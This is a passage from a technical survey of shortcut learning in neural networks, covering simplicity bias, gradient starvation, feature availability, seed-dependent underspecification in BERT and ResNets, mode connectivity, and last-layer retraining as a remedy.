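Yunis (2026), in *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, repeated the experiment with a small four-layer network and a harsher test, in which the digit is swapped for the other one and the photograph stays. The error rose to nearly 100%, so the network followed the digit almost every time. Muon, a newer optimiser that gives relatively more weight to the weaker directions in the gradient, did not help. (These tests only measure outputs. A probe on the activations of five such networks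 still distinguished cars from trucks 65% of the time.)

Yunis eventually got networks to use the photographs. After each round of training, he took the three strongest input directions in every weight matrix and blocked the next network from using them. This removed the first networks' digit detectors, and later networks depended heavily on the photographs, although their error on ordinary new images rose. Networks could therefore learn to use the photographs, but didn't under ordinary training. On larger image networks, Yunis found little with this method that he couldn't also get by training from several random starts.

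In all these datasets the simple feature predicts the label perfectly, so ignoring the others does not lower accuracy on an ordinary test set. Shah and colleagues also tried a linear feature that was only 95% predictive. In 10% of the examples its value was close to zero and uninformative, so a guess based on it would be right half the time. The other 49 features were 7-slabs, each perfectly predictive. Fully connected networks of six sizes scored between 94.0% and 94.9% on new examples. Their accuracy fell to chance when the linear feature was shuffled and did not change when the slabs were. The researchers had searched over learning rates, batch sizes, momentum and weight decay for the best settings.

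The same networks got between 98.4% and 99.9% of their *training* examples right, more than the linear feature alone allows. They must have memorised most of the ambiguous examples, although any one of the slabs would have been enough to classify them correctly. This is the most damaging result for the simplicity view, because the preference for a simple feature lowered accuracy even on new data from the same source.

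### What the theorems cover

Shah and colleagues also proved that a network with one hidden layer of ReLU units behaves this way on a simplified dataset. The first input, $x_1$, is −1 or 1 and always matches the label. The second, $x_2$, is a 3-slab feature, which is 0 for one class and either −1 or 1 for the other. The remaining $d-2$ inputs are random noise. The theorem assumes small random starting weights, large batches and at least on the order of $d^2$ examples, and that only the first layer is trained. Training uses the hinge loss, which falls to zero once a score is on the correct side by at least 1. After a few steps the network almost certainly labels nearly all new examples correctly. Its weights on $x_1$ are then roughly $\sqrt d$ times as large as its weights on $x_2$, which have barely changed.

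Roughly, this happens because the slab feature averages zero in both classes. Early in training, slightly increasing one of its weights helps the examples with $x_2=1$ and hurts those with $x_2=-1$ about equally, so the gradient is close to zero. Changing a weight on $x_1$ in the right direction helps every example. The network can use the slab only by combining the outputs of several hidden units, and by the time it can do that, $x_1$ has already brought the scores close to −1 and 1, where the hinge loss reaches zero.

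Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) object in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* that this dataset is very specialised, and they prove a broader version of the result. The data can contain any number of features, as long as they are independent given the label and exactly one of them separates the classes with a single cut. If an infinitely wide network with one hidden layer is trained on such data with the usual loss for classifiers, and training converges, the final network depends only on that feature. Nobody has extended the proof to deeper networks, whose training is much harder to analyse.

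These results are consistent with earlier theory, in which gradient descent finds the classifier with the largest margin. Morwani and colleagues define the margin as the smallest score that the network gives to a correct label when the overall size of its weights is fixed. A straight cut can produce large scores with small weights, while a boundary with many bends needs larger weights. The network can therefore have the largest margin in this sense and still have a boundary close to the examples. A network that used all 50 features would have a boundary farther from them, so small changes to the input would be less likely to flip its answers.

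### Gradient starvation

The usual explanation for why networks don't learn the other features is *gradient starvation*. Once an easy feature has reduced the error, little gradient remains for learning the rest. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the term for a case where one feature appears in every example of a class and another in only some, so the network learns the second more slowly. Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues developed the idea for cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, in *Gradient Starvation* (2020).

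With labels $y=\pm1$ and a score $f$, the cross-entropy loss on one example is $\log(1+e^{-yf})$. The size of its gradient with respect to the score is

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{yf}},$$

which is also the probability that the network still gives to the wrong label. At a score of 0 this is 0.5. At a correct score of 5 it is 0.0067. Every update that the example contributes to any weight is multiplied by this number, so an example that the network already labels confidently teaches it almost nothing more about *any* feature.

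Suppose two features both match the label in every example, but the easy one is ten times larger in the input, so the score in favour of the correct label is $10w_1+w_2$. Starting from zero, gradient descent raises the easy feature's contribution 100 times as fast as the hard one's, because the larger input makes both the gradient and the effect of each unit of weight ten times larger. If training on the hard feature alone brings the score to 5, the same amount of training on both features brings it to 9.6, of which the hard feature contributes less than 0.1.

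This toy model is linear, and the hard feature's weight gets too little gradient only because the easy feature predicts every label correctly. If both features were sometimes wrong, the examples that the easy feature got wrong would keep producing large gradients until the hard feature's weight was right. An over-parameterised network can memorise those examples instead, and then their gradients shrink too. This probably happened in the experiment with the 95% predictive feature.

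Pezeshki and colleagues call a feature starved if strengthening another feature lowers the trained network's response to it. They prove that the stronger of two features starves the weaker when there are two classes, the features are slightly coupled and the network is so wide that its output is effectively linear in its weights. They also show the effect in an ordinary small network with 500 hidden units. Trained on two interlocking crescents of points, it learned a curved boundary that used both coordinates. When they moved the crescents just far enough apart for a straight line to separate them, the network learned a nearly straight boundary and barely used the second coordinate. Longer training, dropout, weight decay and a different optimiser did not restore the curved boundary.

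If the loss of gradient is the cause, keeping the scores small should help, because examples with small scores keep contributing to the gradient. Pezeshki and colleagues therefore added a penalty on the squared score, which they call *spectral decoupling*. On the CelebA portraits, worst-group accuracy rose from 40.4% to 83.2%, while average accuracy fell from 94.6% to 91.6%. This is a large gain for a method that needs no labels for the shortcut, although it required four extra settings, tuned separately for the two classes.

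Their experiment with coloured digits is harder to interpret. The colour agreed with the label 80% to 90% of the time in training and 10% of the time in the test, and the penalty raised test accuracy from 23.7% to 68.4%. But a quarter of the labels in this dataset are deliberately wrong, so the digit's shape agrees with the label only 75% of the time. Colour is the better predictor in training, so even a learner with no bias towards easy features would use it. Pezeshki and colleagues also chose the settings using the test data, as they did for the methods they compared against. They found that the penalised network still learned the colour, but its predictions from colour were less confident, so the shape could override them.

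They illustrate the problem with a chess book in which a red arrow marks the best move in every position. A reader who follows the arrows gets every move in the book right, so has no reason to learn chess. They see no harm in learning the arrows, only in learning nothing else. They also point out that starvation can be useful when the easy feature works on new data as well, because a network that ignores the weaker features is less likely to overfit to them. This is close to the simplicity view's explanation of ordinary test accuracy.

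### Predictivity and availability

In most datasets the easy feature is also a good predictor, so it is hard to tell why a network uses it. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) separates *predictivity*, which is how often a feature indicates the correct label, from *availability*, which is how easily a network can extract the feature from the input.

Hermann and colleagues generated data with two features, a core feature that predicted the label correctly 90% of the time and a shortcut that did so at most that often. They embedded both in an input of 100 numbers and made the shortcut more available by multiplying its part of the input by a constant. Even the best possible classifier makes some use of a shortcut that carries information, so they define *shortcut bias* as the network's reliance on the shortcut minus the optimal classifier's reliance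 on it.

When both features were right 90% of the time, the networks preferred the more available one. When the shortcut was amplified enough, they could prefer it even if it was less predictive than the core feature. Deeper networks had a stronger bias toward the available feature. Networks with linear units had little of this bias, but a single hidden layer of ReLU or tanh units was enough to produce it.

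For a very wide two-layer ReLU network, Hermann and colleagues derived a rule for how a feature's size in the input trades off against how well it predicts the label. Let $a$ be a feature's amplification and $\mu$ the distance of each class's average from zero, in units of the spread within the class. The network is more sensitive to the feature with the larger product $a\mu$. A feature that is right 90% of the time has $\mu\approx1.28$, and one that is right 85% of the time has $\mu\approx1.04$, so the network favours the less accurate feature once it is more than about 1.24 times as large in the input. The derivation assumes tightly clustered data and approximates the network's behaviour with a quadratic. The difference between the features appears only in the ninth derivative of the sensitivity measure, so the rule is a better guide to the direction of the bias than to its size.

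In images, larger features can be more available to a network. Hermann and colleagues trained a standard image network, ResNet-18, on pictures of a coloured circle and a coloured square, in which each shape's colour helped predict the label. When the circle had four times the square's area, the network relied more on the circle's colour, even when the square's colour predicted the label better. Backgrounds usually take up more of a photograph than the object in front of them, which may partly explain why networks use them so readily.

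They tested this on images built from the Waterbirds data, in which the bird predicted the label 99% of the time. As the background became more predictive, accuracy on images where the bird and background indicated different labels fell much faster than it would for an optimal classifier. Shrinking the background or removing its colour improved this accuracy. These changes made the background harder to use without changing how well it predicted the label, so they are good evidence that availability matters on its own.

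### Why some features are learned faster

Availability, so far, is mostly a name for whatever makes a network use a feature more than it should. One attempt to calculate it uses the *neural tangent kernel*, which measures how much a small training step on one input $x'$ changes the network's score for another input $x$:

$$K(x,x')=\sum_{w}\frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial w}\,\frac{\partial f(x')}{\partial w},$$

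where the sum runs over all the weights. In an extremely wide network the kernel stays almost constant during training. One can then split the error into separate patterns across the examples, called eigenfunctions, that training corrects independently of one another. Each has an eigenvalue $\lambda$ that sets its speed. When the loss is the squared error, the part of the error in a given pattern shrinks in proportion to $e^{-\eta\lambda t}$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $t$ the training time. If one pattern's eigenvalue is 100 times another's, then by the time the error in the first has fallen to 1% of its starting value, 95.5% of the error in the second remains.

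Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, showed that shortcut features can be patterns with large eigenvalues. They studied linear networks on data that forms clusters, such as waterbirds on water and waterbirds on land. Patterns that correspond to large clusters have large eigenvalues. If most training examples follow the shortcut, those examples form the largest clusters, and the network learns the shortcut first.

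The large clusters can also dominate after training has finished. Suppose the cluster centres are at right angles to one another and at distance 1 from the origin, and every cluster has variance $\sigma^2$ in each direction. In the trained network, the direction of a cluster that holds a share $\pi$ of the data gets a weight of size

$$\frac{\pi}{\sigma^2+\pi}.$$

If a class makes up half the data and 95% of its examples follow the shortcut, its two clusters hold 47.5% and 2.5% of the data. When the scatter $\sigma^2$ is 1, the large cluster's direction gets about 13 times the weight of the small one's. When $\sigma^2=0.01$, the ratio is only 1.4, and with no scatter the weights are equal. Scatter matters because a large weight on the small cluster's direction would also amplify the noise in everything else, and the cluster has too few examples to justify that.

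A result by Lim and colleagues on linear networks limits what gradient starvation can explain. They prove that as the spectral decoupling penalty grows, the decision boundary approaches the one that squared-error loss gives, which still leans towards the shortcut. Keeping the network's scores small can therefore reduce reliance on a shortcut without removing it.

Lim and colleagues find shortcuts in linear networks, where Hermann and colleagues found almost no bias, because the two groups measure different things. The trained network in the formula above is the best linear fit to the training distribution, so the data justify its reliance on the shortcut. Hermann and colleagues subtract this justified reliance from their measure of bias. Some shortcut learning is a correct response to training data that differ from the data people care about, and can be explained without any change to the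 network's biases.

Lim and colleagues also tested the idea on ResNet-18, which is neither linear nor infinitely wide. They scored a set of labels by how closely it aligned with the kernel's largest eigenvalues. On Waterbirds and CelebA, the shortcut labels scored higher than the true ones. But they had identified the shortcut labels from the trained network's predictions on the test set, so the comparison partly reflects what the network had already learned. A cleaner test used digits with a small patch in the corner as the shortcut. In a simpler two-layer network, the shortcut's score rose as the patch grew from one pixel to seven by seven, which agrees with Hermann and colleagues' finding about size.

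### Defining a shortcut formally

Researchers have used the word "shortcut" in at least three ways: for a feature that works on ordinary test data but fails elsewhere, for one whose link to the label is not causal, and for one that tiny changes to the input can disrupt. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (Li, Gai and Zhang, 2026) proposes a single definition, in which a feature is a shortcut only relative to another feature and for a particular network.

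Take two features, $\alpha$ and $\beta$, and consider all pairs of inputs that differ in $\alpha$ but agree in $\beta$. Over those pairs, let

$$S_\alpha=P(\text{same predicted label})-P(\text{same true label}).$$

A negative value means that the network separates inputs that belong together, merely because they differ in $\alpha$. $S_\beta$ is the same quantity with the features exchanged. The feature $\alpha$ is a shortcut relative to $\beta$ if $S_\alpha<S_\beta$, and the size of the shortcut bias is $(S_\beta-S_\alpha)/2$.

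For the X-ray example, where the intended function uses the lungs and all four kinds of input are equally common, the definition gives these values:

| Function learned | $S$ for hospital | $S$ for lungs | Shortcut bias of hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lungs | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Hospital | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| AND | −½ | ½ | ½ |
| OR | −½ | ½ | ½ |

These values match the ordinary sense of the word, including for AND and OR, which correctly come out as half dependent on the hospital. But the calculation needs conflict examples. A core feature, which Li and colleagues define as one that matches the true label on every input, can never be a shortcut under this definition.

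Li and colleagues also prove that any network that is sometimes right and sometimes wrong has a shortcut relative to the core feature. This follows almost automatically from their definition, because a feature can be any function of the input with as many values as there are classes, so the network's own output counts as one. They say that a shortcut should be both misleading and easy to learn, but their formula captures only the first condition. The formula is useful for measuring how much a network relies on a feature that someone has already named, but it does not help predict which feature a network will use.

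### When the easy feature is sometimes wrong

The most extreme results come from datasets in which the easy feature agrees with the label in all or nearly all training examples. No joined image pairs a zero with a truck, so nothing in the training data suggests that the photograph matters more than the digit. Even the 95% predictive feature never clearly indicates the wrong label. It is uninformative in a tenth of the examples, whereas the background of a waterbird on land clearly indicates a landbird. *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (2025) makes a related criticism, that earlier measures of simplicity bias all rely on carefully controlled datasets.

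With clear conflict examples, the easy feature often has an early advantage that fades as training continues. In Li and colleagues' experiments with coloured digits, the network learned the colour quickly and only later came to rely mainly on the digit. Adding random noise to the images strengthened the shortcut, and training with smaller batches weakened it. Li and colleagues explain the effect of batch size with a model in which training examples compete to influence the weights, but the model assumes that the network contains separate parts for the core feature and the shortcut. Changing the batch size does not always help, since Shah and colleagues also varied it and their networks still ignored the slabs.

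More data can also overcome an easier feature's advantage. Paren paired an eight-bit parity feature that was right 85% of the time with a second parity feature of six to twelve bits, and varied the second feature's reliability. The data included examples on which only the more reliable feature gave the right answer. With at least 80,000 examples, both the transformer and the plain layered network learned to use the more reliable feature in every case, even when it was harder. The transformer trained for longer on larger datasets, so it had time to learn that feature. This agrees with the compression account of Marty and colleagues, in which a network adopts a harder rule once the easy rule has made enough mistakes. Two features may be an easy case, though, because both networks struggled when Paren paired five weak, easy features with one perfect but harder feature.

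## The view that chance decides among equally good fits

Two training runs on the same data often produce networks that have learned different functions. If simplicity or ease of extraction settled which function a network learns, the two functions should be much the same. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure *underspecified* if it can return many networks that do equally well on new data from the training source but behave differently elsewhere. Which network it returns can depend on the random seed, the number that fixes the starting weights and the order of the training examples.

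D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecified problems from cases where the shortcut improves accuracy on the training source. For example, doctors draw ink marks around skin lesions they judge to be cancerous, so a network that uses the ink will score better than one that doesn't, and every run should end up using it. In an underspecified problem, the intended function would score as well as the shortcut, so different runs may learn different functions. To find out which kind of problem they had, they trained many networks that differed only in seed and compared them on *stress tests*, inputs chosen to reveal differences that don't show up on an ordinary test set.

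### Equal scores, unequal behaviour

In one case they trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image network, on ImageNet with different random seeds. Accuracy on ordinary test images averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.11 percentage points. On heavily pixelated copies of the same images it averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. If the networks' errors on the 50,000 images were independent accidents, the standard deviation would be at most about 0.2 points, so some networks really were better than others at recognising pixelated objects. A network's accuracy on ordinary images barely predicted its accuracy on the pixelated ones.

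The effect persisted with more data. D'Amour and colleagues also fine-tuned (trained further, on a new task) a larger network that had already learned from about 300 million images. Its accuracy on ordinary images rose to 86.2%, again with a standard deviation of about 0.1 points, but on images with greatly reduced contrast the standard deviation was 1.9 points.

Their second case concerns BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. They pretrained it five times with different seeds, then fine-tuned each copy 20 times to score how similar two sentences are. All 100 networks agreed well with human judges, with correlations between 0.87 and 0.90. For the stress test, each network scored how similar a sentence about, say, a doctor was to the same sentence about a man and to the same sentence about a woman. D'Amour and colleagues compared the gap between the two scores, over many professions,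 with the share of women who work in each one. The correlation ranged from 0.3 to 0.7 depending on the seeds, and the more accurate networks were not much more prone to the stereotype. In a related task, working out which person a pronoun refers to, networks from the same pretraining run tended to resemble one another, so part of the difference between networks arose during pretraining.

### A hundred runs of BERT

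The best-known example is *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, in which McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned BERT 100 times on MNLI, a large collection of sentence pairs. The network has to decide whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. Every run started from the same pretrained weights, and only the starting weights of the small classifier on top and the order of the examples changed.

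On ordinary MNLI examples, all 100 networks scored between 83.6% and 84.8%, and two networks gave the same answer 93.1% of the time on average. McCoy and colleagues then tested them on HANS, which is designed so that shortcuts based on word overlap fail. In MNLI, a second sentence that reuses the words of the first usually follows from it. HANS includes conflict examples in which it doesn't, such as "The judge thanked the nurse" followed by "The nurse thanked the judge". Guessing would give 50% accuracy on the conflict examples for word overlap, but the networks' accuracy ranged from 5% to 55%. When the second sentence swapped the subject and object of the first, accuracy ranged from 0% to 66%.

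McCoy and colleagues suggest that the loss has many local minima (points where no small change to the weights reduces it) and that BERT's biases are too weak to favour one over another. Small chance differences between training runs would then determine which minimum each run reaches.

Choosing the run with the best ordinary score is unlikely to help. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) reports 1,000 fine-tunings of the same size of BERT on a paraphrase task. The top 15% of runs on one held-out set were only 0.09 points better than average on another. Most of the apparent differences between runs came from the particular examples in the test set. Runs of a larger BERT varied much more, and most of those differences were real.

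### What happens when one averages the weights

Another way to compare networks, which needs no stress test, is to look at their weights. Take two trained networks with weights $\theta_A$ and $\theta_B$ and move in a straight line from one to the other:

$$\theta_\alpha=(1-\alpha)\,\theta_A+\alpha\,\theta_B,\qquad 0\le\alpha\le1.$$

At $\alpha=\tfrac12$ every weight is the average of the two. The *barrier* between the networks is the largest amount by which the loss along this line exceeds a straight-line blend of the losses at its ends:

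$$\max_{\alpha}\Big[L(\theta_\alpha)-(1-\alpha)L(\theta_A)-\alpha L(\theta_B)\Big].$$

If there is no barrier, the two networks have *linear mode connectivity*, and one can think of them as lying in the same basin of the loss.

A barrier doesn't prove that two networks compute different functions. For example, a network with two ReLU units can compute $\text{ReLU}(x)-\text{ReLU}(-x)$, which equals $x$. Listing the two units in the opposite order leaves the outputs unchanged but flips the sign of every weight, so averaging the two versions' weights gives a network that always outputs 0. Researchers therefore try to match up the units before averaging. The absence of a barrier also doesn't prove that two networks use the same feature. The linear X-ray model, for example, has no barrier between the lungs-only and hospital-only weights.

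In practice, barriers can help predict how networks generalise. In *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022) compared the five of the 100 BERT networks that did best on the word-overlap conflict examples with the five that did worst. The loss on ordinary MNLI examples rose sharply between a good network and a bad one, but two good networks were well connected, and so were two bad ones. Matching up the units made no difference. When Juneja and colleagues grouped all the networks by the barriers between them, the groups predicted accuracy on HANS, although the barriers were measured only on ordinary examples. The groups also differed somewhat in accuracy on ordinary examples, so they did not fit equally well.

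Neither basin corresponds to the intended function. Networks in the smaller one treat a sentence roughly as an unordered set of words. Those in the larger one are sensitive to grammar but tend to use a different shortcut, which assumes that a sentence implies every clause inside it. (On this rule, "If it rained, the match ended" implies "It rained".)

Longer training does not reliably correct a bad start, so an early accident can have a permanent effect. In a similar experiment with paraphrases, networks near the border between the groups sometimes drifted towards the better one, while those near the middle of either group moved further into that group.

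Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues (2022), in *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity*, found barriers in image networks as well. They added a small box to CIFAR-10 images, whose position indicated the label, and trained some networks with the box and others without it. A barrier separated networks that used the box from those that used the object, even after the researchers matched the units, though a curved path with low loss still connected them. Lubana and colleagues conjecture that two networks rely on different features whenever no reordering of their units removes the barrier between them. They prove this only for a simple network on simplified data. Because they gave the two kinds of network different training data, their experiment doesn't show that a change of seed alone would make an image network switch features. Juneja and colleagues note that earlier studies of image classifiers had usually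 found separate runs in the same basin once the units were matched. That finding favours the views that expect every run to learn the same thing.

Lubana and colleagues used this link to reduce a network's reliance on the box. They first trained the network on images, 60% of which contained the box, then fine-tuned it on 2,500 images without boxes. The network still followed the box, and its accuracy was 23.6% when they moved the boxes to random positions. They then added one term to the training loss that pushes the network across a barrier, and another that makes its internal activations similar with and without the box. Accuracy with randomly placed boxes rose to 73.4%.

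### Training networks to disagree

If several functions fit the data equally well, one response is to learn more than one and choose between them afterwards. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) proposes a method for this called DivDis. It uses one network with two or more *heads*, separate final layers that each make their own prediction. Every head has to fit the labelled training data. The heads also receive unlabelled inputs from the setting where people will use the network, and training pushes their predictions on these inputs to be statistically independent.

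It would not be enough to ask for different answers, since a head that always reversed another's answers on the unlabelled inputs would still depend on the same feature. DivDis therefore minimises the mutual information between the answers $a$ and $b$ of two heads,

$$I=\sum_{a,b}p(a,b)\,\log_2\frac{p(a,b)}{p(a)\,p(b)},$$

which measures how much one answer reveals about the other. Suppose the unlabelled X-rays contain all four combinations of lungs and hospital equally often. Two heads that both use the hospital have a mutual information of 1 bit, and reversing one of them leaves it at 1. AND and OR have 0.12 bits. Of the four functions that fit the two training rows, only the lung and hospital functions have none, so these are the two that the method should find.

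A person then labels a few of the inputs on which the heads disagree most and keeps the head that gets more of them right. In the X-ray example, one NIH image of cloudy lungs would be enough to choose between the heads.

Lee and colleagues tested DivDis on a version of Waterbirds without the 240 conflict examples, so that the background predicted every training label. Worst-group accuracy was 82.4%. However, the unlabelled images included birds on unusual backgrounds, so the method had access to the missing combinations without their labels. On the ordinary CelebA portraits, DivDis had a worst-group accuracy of 55.0%. An earlier method reached 81.1% when its developers could tune it with labels for the shortcut, and 40.6% when they could not.

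D-BAT, from Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues (2022), in *Agree to Disagree*, trains separate networks one after the other. The first learns in the standard way. The second must fit the same labels but pays a penalty on each unlabelled input where it agrees with the first:

$$-\log\big(p_1(1-p_2)+(1-p_1)\,p_2\big).$$

$p_1$ and $p_2$ are the probabilities that the two networks give to label 1, and the expression inside the logarithm is the chance that their labels would differ if each were drawn at random with these probabilities. If $p_1$ is 0.9, the penalty is 1.71 when $p_2$ is also 0.9, and 0.20 when $p_2$ is 0.1. Pagliardini and colleagues prove that, in the two-row case, if the first network has learned the hospital function and the unlabelled inputs are the two missing combinations, the second will learn the lung function.

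They also tested D-BAT on digits in which each numeral had its own colour. With colours assigned at random in the test, standard training scored 12.3% and D-BAT 90.2%. On digits joined to photographs, where Shah and colleagues had found that networks ignore the photograph, the scores were 50.0% and 73.3%. But D-BAT reached only 58.0% when the unlabelled photographs showed animals and other objects instead of the cars and trucks in the test. If the unlabelled inputs are easy to tell apart from the training data, the second network can reverse its answers on them without learning a new feature.

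### How much is left to chance

These experiments also contain the main evidence against the chance view. If the seed randomly determined whether a network learned the bird or the background, training two ordinary networks and keeping the better one should often work. Lee and colleagues tried this on their version of Waterbirds, and using the extra labels to choose the better network raised worst-group accuracy only from 34.8% to 36.0%. In Pagliardini and colleagues' runs on the joined images, standard training scored 50.0% with a standard deviation of 0.0, because every seed led to the shortcut. If 95% of seeds lead to the shortcut, it takes 45 runs to have a 90% chance of finding one that doesn't, which is why these methods have to force the networks to differ.

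In the BERT experiments, the seed affected how strongly a network relied on word overlap, but hardly any run avoided it. Average accuracy on the three kinds of conflict example in HANS was 28%, 5% and 13%, all far below guessing. On the second kind, where the shortcut is to treat a sentence as implying any unbroken run of its own words, the best of the 100 networks got 14%. Similarly, pixelation lowered the ImageNet networks' accuracy by 56 points on average, more than 20 times the standard deviation between seeds. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) also found consistently poor accuracy on conflict examples after standard training when the shortcut was strong, even though the networks often labelled every conflict example in the training set correctly.

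Chance therefore mostly produces variation around a common bias, though that variation can be large. *Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (2026) compared six seeds of a speech recogniser based on a language model. The share of words it got wrong differed by at most 0.04 percentage points on recordings like those in training, but by 8.57 points on Common Voice, a collection of recordings by volunteers. Much of the seeds' effect on the gap between accents came from differences in overall accuracy. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) measured the share of inputs for which one can prove that small changes won't alter the network's answer. Over ten seeds, this share had a standard deviation of 28.8% and a range of 83 points.

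Other properties hardly depend on the seed. *From Parallels to Divergence* (2026) trained language models with three seeds in each of 96 configurations and tested them on 34 grammatical phenomena. On a scale from 0 to 1, the median gap between the best and worst seed was 0.020, and the gap was at most 0.160 in nine cases out of ten. But three seeds will often miss a rare outcome. The scale also deliberately compresses differences below chance, so a model that always picks the wrong sentence and one that guesses differ by only 0.07.

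Chance matters most when the training data and the network's biases leave two rules closely matched. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) trained small language models with 80 random seeds to turn statements into questions. The training data fitted both a rule based on grammatical structure and a simpler one based on word order. The test included sentences on which the two rules conflict. With some mixtures of training sentences, the networks split into two groups, one scoring close to 100% on these sentences by following the grammatical rule and the other close to 0% by following word order. The odds of ending up in each group depended on the data and the size of the network. When 90% of the training sentences favoured the grammatical rule, networks with three layers clustered around 70%, so they applied neither rule consistently. Most networks with six layers reached 100%, but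 a few seeds still led to 0%.

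## The view that the intended features are learned but underused

Networks trained on a strongly biased dataset usually fail on conflict examples. Kirichenko and colleagues argue that such a network has often learned the core feature anyway and fails because its final layer gives the shortcut too much weight.

Their main example is Waterbirds. Besides the 240 conflict examples, its training set has 3,498 landbirds on land and 1,057 waterbirds on water. Kirichenko and colleagues took a ResNet-50 already pretrained on ImageNet and trained it further on four versions of this data. They then tested each network on ordinary images and on the same birds against plain grey. These are the worst-group accuracies:

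| Training images | Ordinary test images | Birds on grey |
|---|---|---|
| Background matches the bird in 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| Background matches the bird in 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| Background matches the bird in 100% | 38.4% | 94.0% |
| Birds on grey only | 75.2% | 95.5% |

The network in the third row was trained without any conflict examples, and it mislabelled most of the test images in its worst group. But when the background was removed, it recognised birds almost as well as a network trained on birds alone. The bird must therefore have affected its answers on ordinary images too, although the background usually outweighed it.

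The result also holds in reverse. When the task was to label the background and the bird was the shortcut, worst-group accuracy was 36.1%, and it rose to 92.7% once the bird was removed. So networks don't always rely on the background over the bird.

The network in the last row of the table was trained only on images with grey backgrounds, so it can't have learned from those images that water goes with waterbirds. Yet its worst-group accuracy on ordinary images was about the same as the standard network's. A low score on conflict examples alone therefore doesn't prove that a network learned a shortcut from its training data.

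### Retraining the last layer

The final layer of a ResNet-50 computes each class's score as a weighted sum of its 2,048 input activations. On Waterbirds, Kirichenko and colleagues found that the score for a whole image is roughly the sum of the scores for the bird alone and the background alone.

A toy version has one feature $b$, which is 1 for a waterbird and −1 for a landbird, and another feature $g$, which is 1 for water and −1 for land. Suppose training gives the bird a weight of 2 and the background a weight of 3:

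$$\text{score}=2b+3g,$$

where a positive score means "waterbird". When bird and background match, the score is 5 or −5 and the label is right. A waterbird on land scores 2 − 3 = −1, so the network calls it a landbird, and it gets a landbird on water wrong in the same way. On a grey background $g$ is 0, and the score of 2 or −2 gives the right label. Changing the weights to 3 and 2 would be enough to correct every conflict image, without any change to how the network computes $b$ and $g$.

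Last-layer retraining is a way to find better weights of this kind. Researchers first train the whole network in the standard way, then discard its final layer and freeze the rest. They run a small set of images through the frozen part and record the activations. This set contains equal numbers from all four groups, so the background no longer helps to predict the bird. They then fit a new last layer to these activations by logistic regression, with a penalty that pushes the weights of unhelpful units to zero. On Waterbirds, Kirichenko and colleagues used about 500 held-out images for this step. They repeated it ten times with different balanced subsets and averaged the weights.

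Worst-group accuracy rose from 74.9% to 92.9% on Waterbirds and from 46.9% to 88.3% on the CelebA portraits, while average accuracy fell by about four points on each. For networks that had seen no conflict examples before retraining, the method raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 31.9% to 89.9%. With one choice of training settings, the original network scored only 24.1%, but a new last layer still raised this to 88.0%. The balanced images alone could not explain these gains, because training every layer from scratch on the same kind of balanced data gave 35.6%.

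Methods designed to prevent shortcut learning provide further support. *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues, 2022) compared standard training with group DRO, which uses labels for the shortcut to reduce the loss on the worst group during training. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was 68.8% with standard training and 90.6% with group DRO. After the last layer was retrained, the figures were 91.1% and 90.0%. On the other datasets, methods of this kind gained at most one or two points over standard training once both had a new last layer. Most of their advantage seems to come from better weights in the last layer, with little improvement in the features below it.

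Why would standard training choose poor weights for good features? One reason is that it favours small weights, and a feature that varies more can produce the same score with a smaller weight. Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026), in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*, work this out for a linear classifier with a penalty on the squared weights. If a direction in the activations has variance $\lambda$, a typical contribution of size $v$ to the score costs

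$$\frac{v^2}{\lambda}.$$

If the background's direction has nine times the variance of the bird's, a classifier can rely on the background with a ninth of the squared weight it would need for the bird. Holstege and colleagues remove this advantage by *whitening* the activations, which means rescaling them so that every direction has the same variance. In a simulation where the shortcut was five times as large as the core feature, the ordinary classifier relied on the shortcut and used random noise to fit the conflict examples. After whitening, worst-group accuracy was nearly perfect as long as there were fewer noise inputs than training examples. Whitening also improved results on standard benchmarks, and it doesn't require labels for the shortcut.

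### What a successful probe shows

Retraining the last layer is the same as training a probe for the core feature. But the original network may not have used the information a probe finds, and it may not have learned that information during training.

Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, found examples of both. They gave an untrained AlexNet, an older image network, images of large letters made from many copies of a small letter. A probe on its last convolutional layer identified either letter more than 60% of the time, compared with 4.3% for guessing. On images of coloured shapes, a probe could read the colour from the untrained network perfectly. In another experiment, they trained a network on 32 yes/no inputs, half of which encoded an easy feature. Even when that feature was unrelated to the label, a probe could still recover it fairly well after training.

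Measuring feature reliance shows whether a network uses a feature. To find out whether the network learned the feature during training, one has to run the same probe on the trained network and on one that has not had that training. The comparison is an untrained network with the same architecture if training started from scratch, or the pretrained network before training on the new data if it started from ImageNet weights.

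Kirichenko and colleagues ran the second of these comparisons. The table gives worst-group accuracy after last-layer retraining:

| Where the rest of the network was trained | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet only | 88.7% | 73.1% |
| The dataset only | 53.9% | 85.0% |
| ImageNet, then the dataset | 92.9% | 88.3% |

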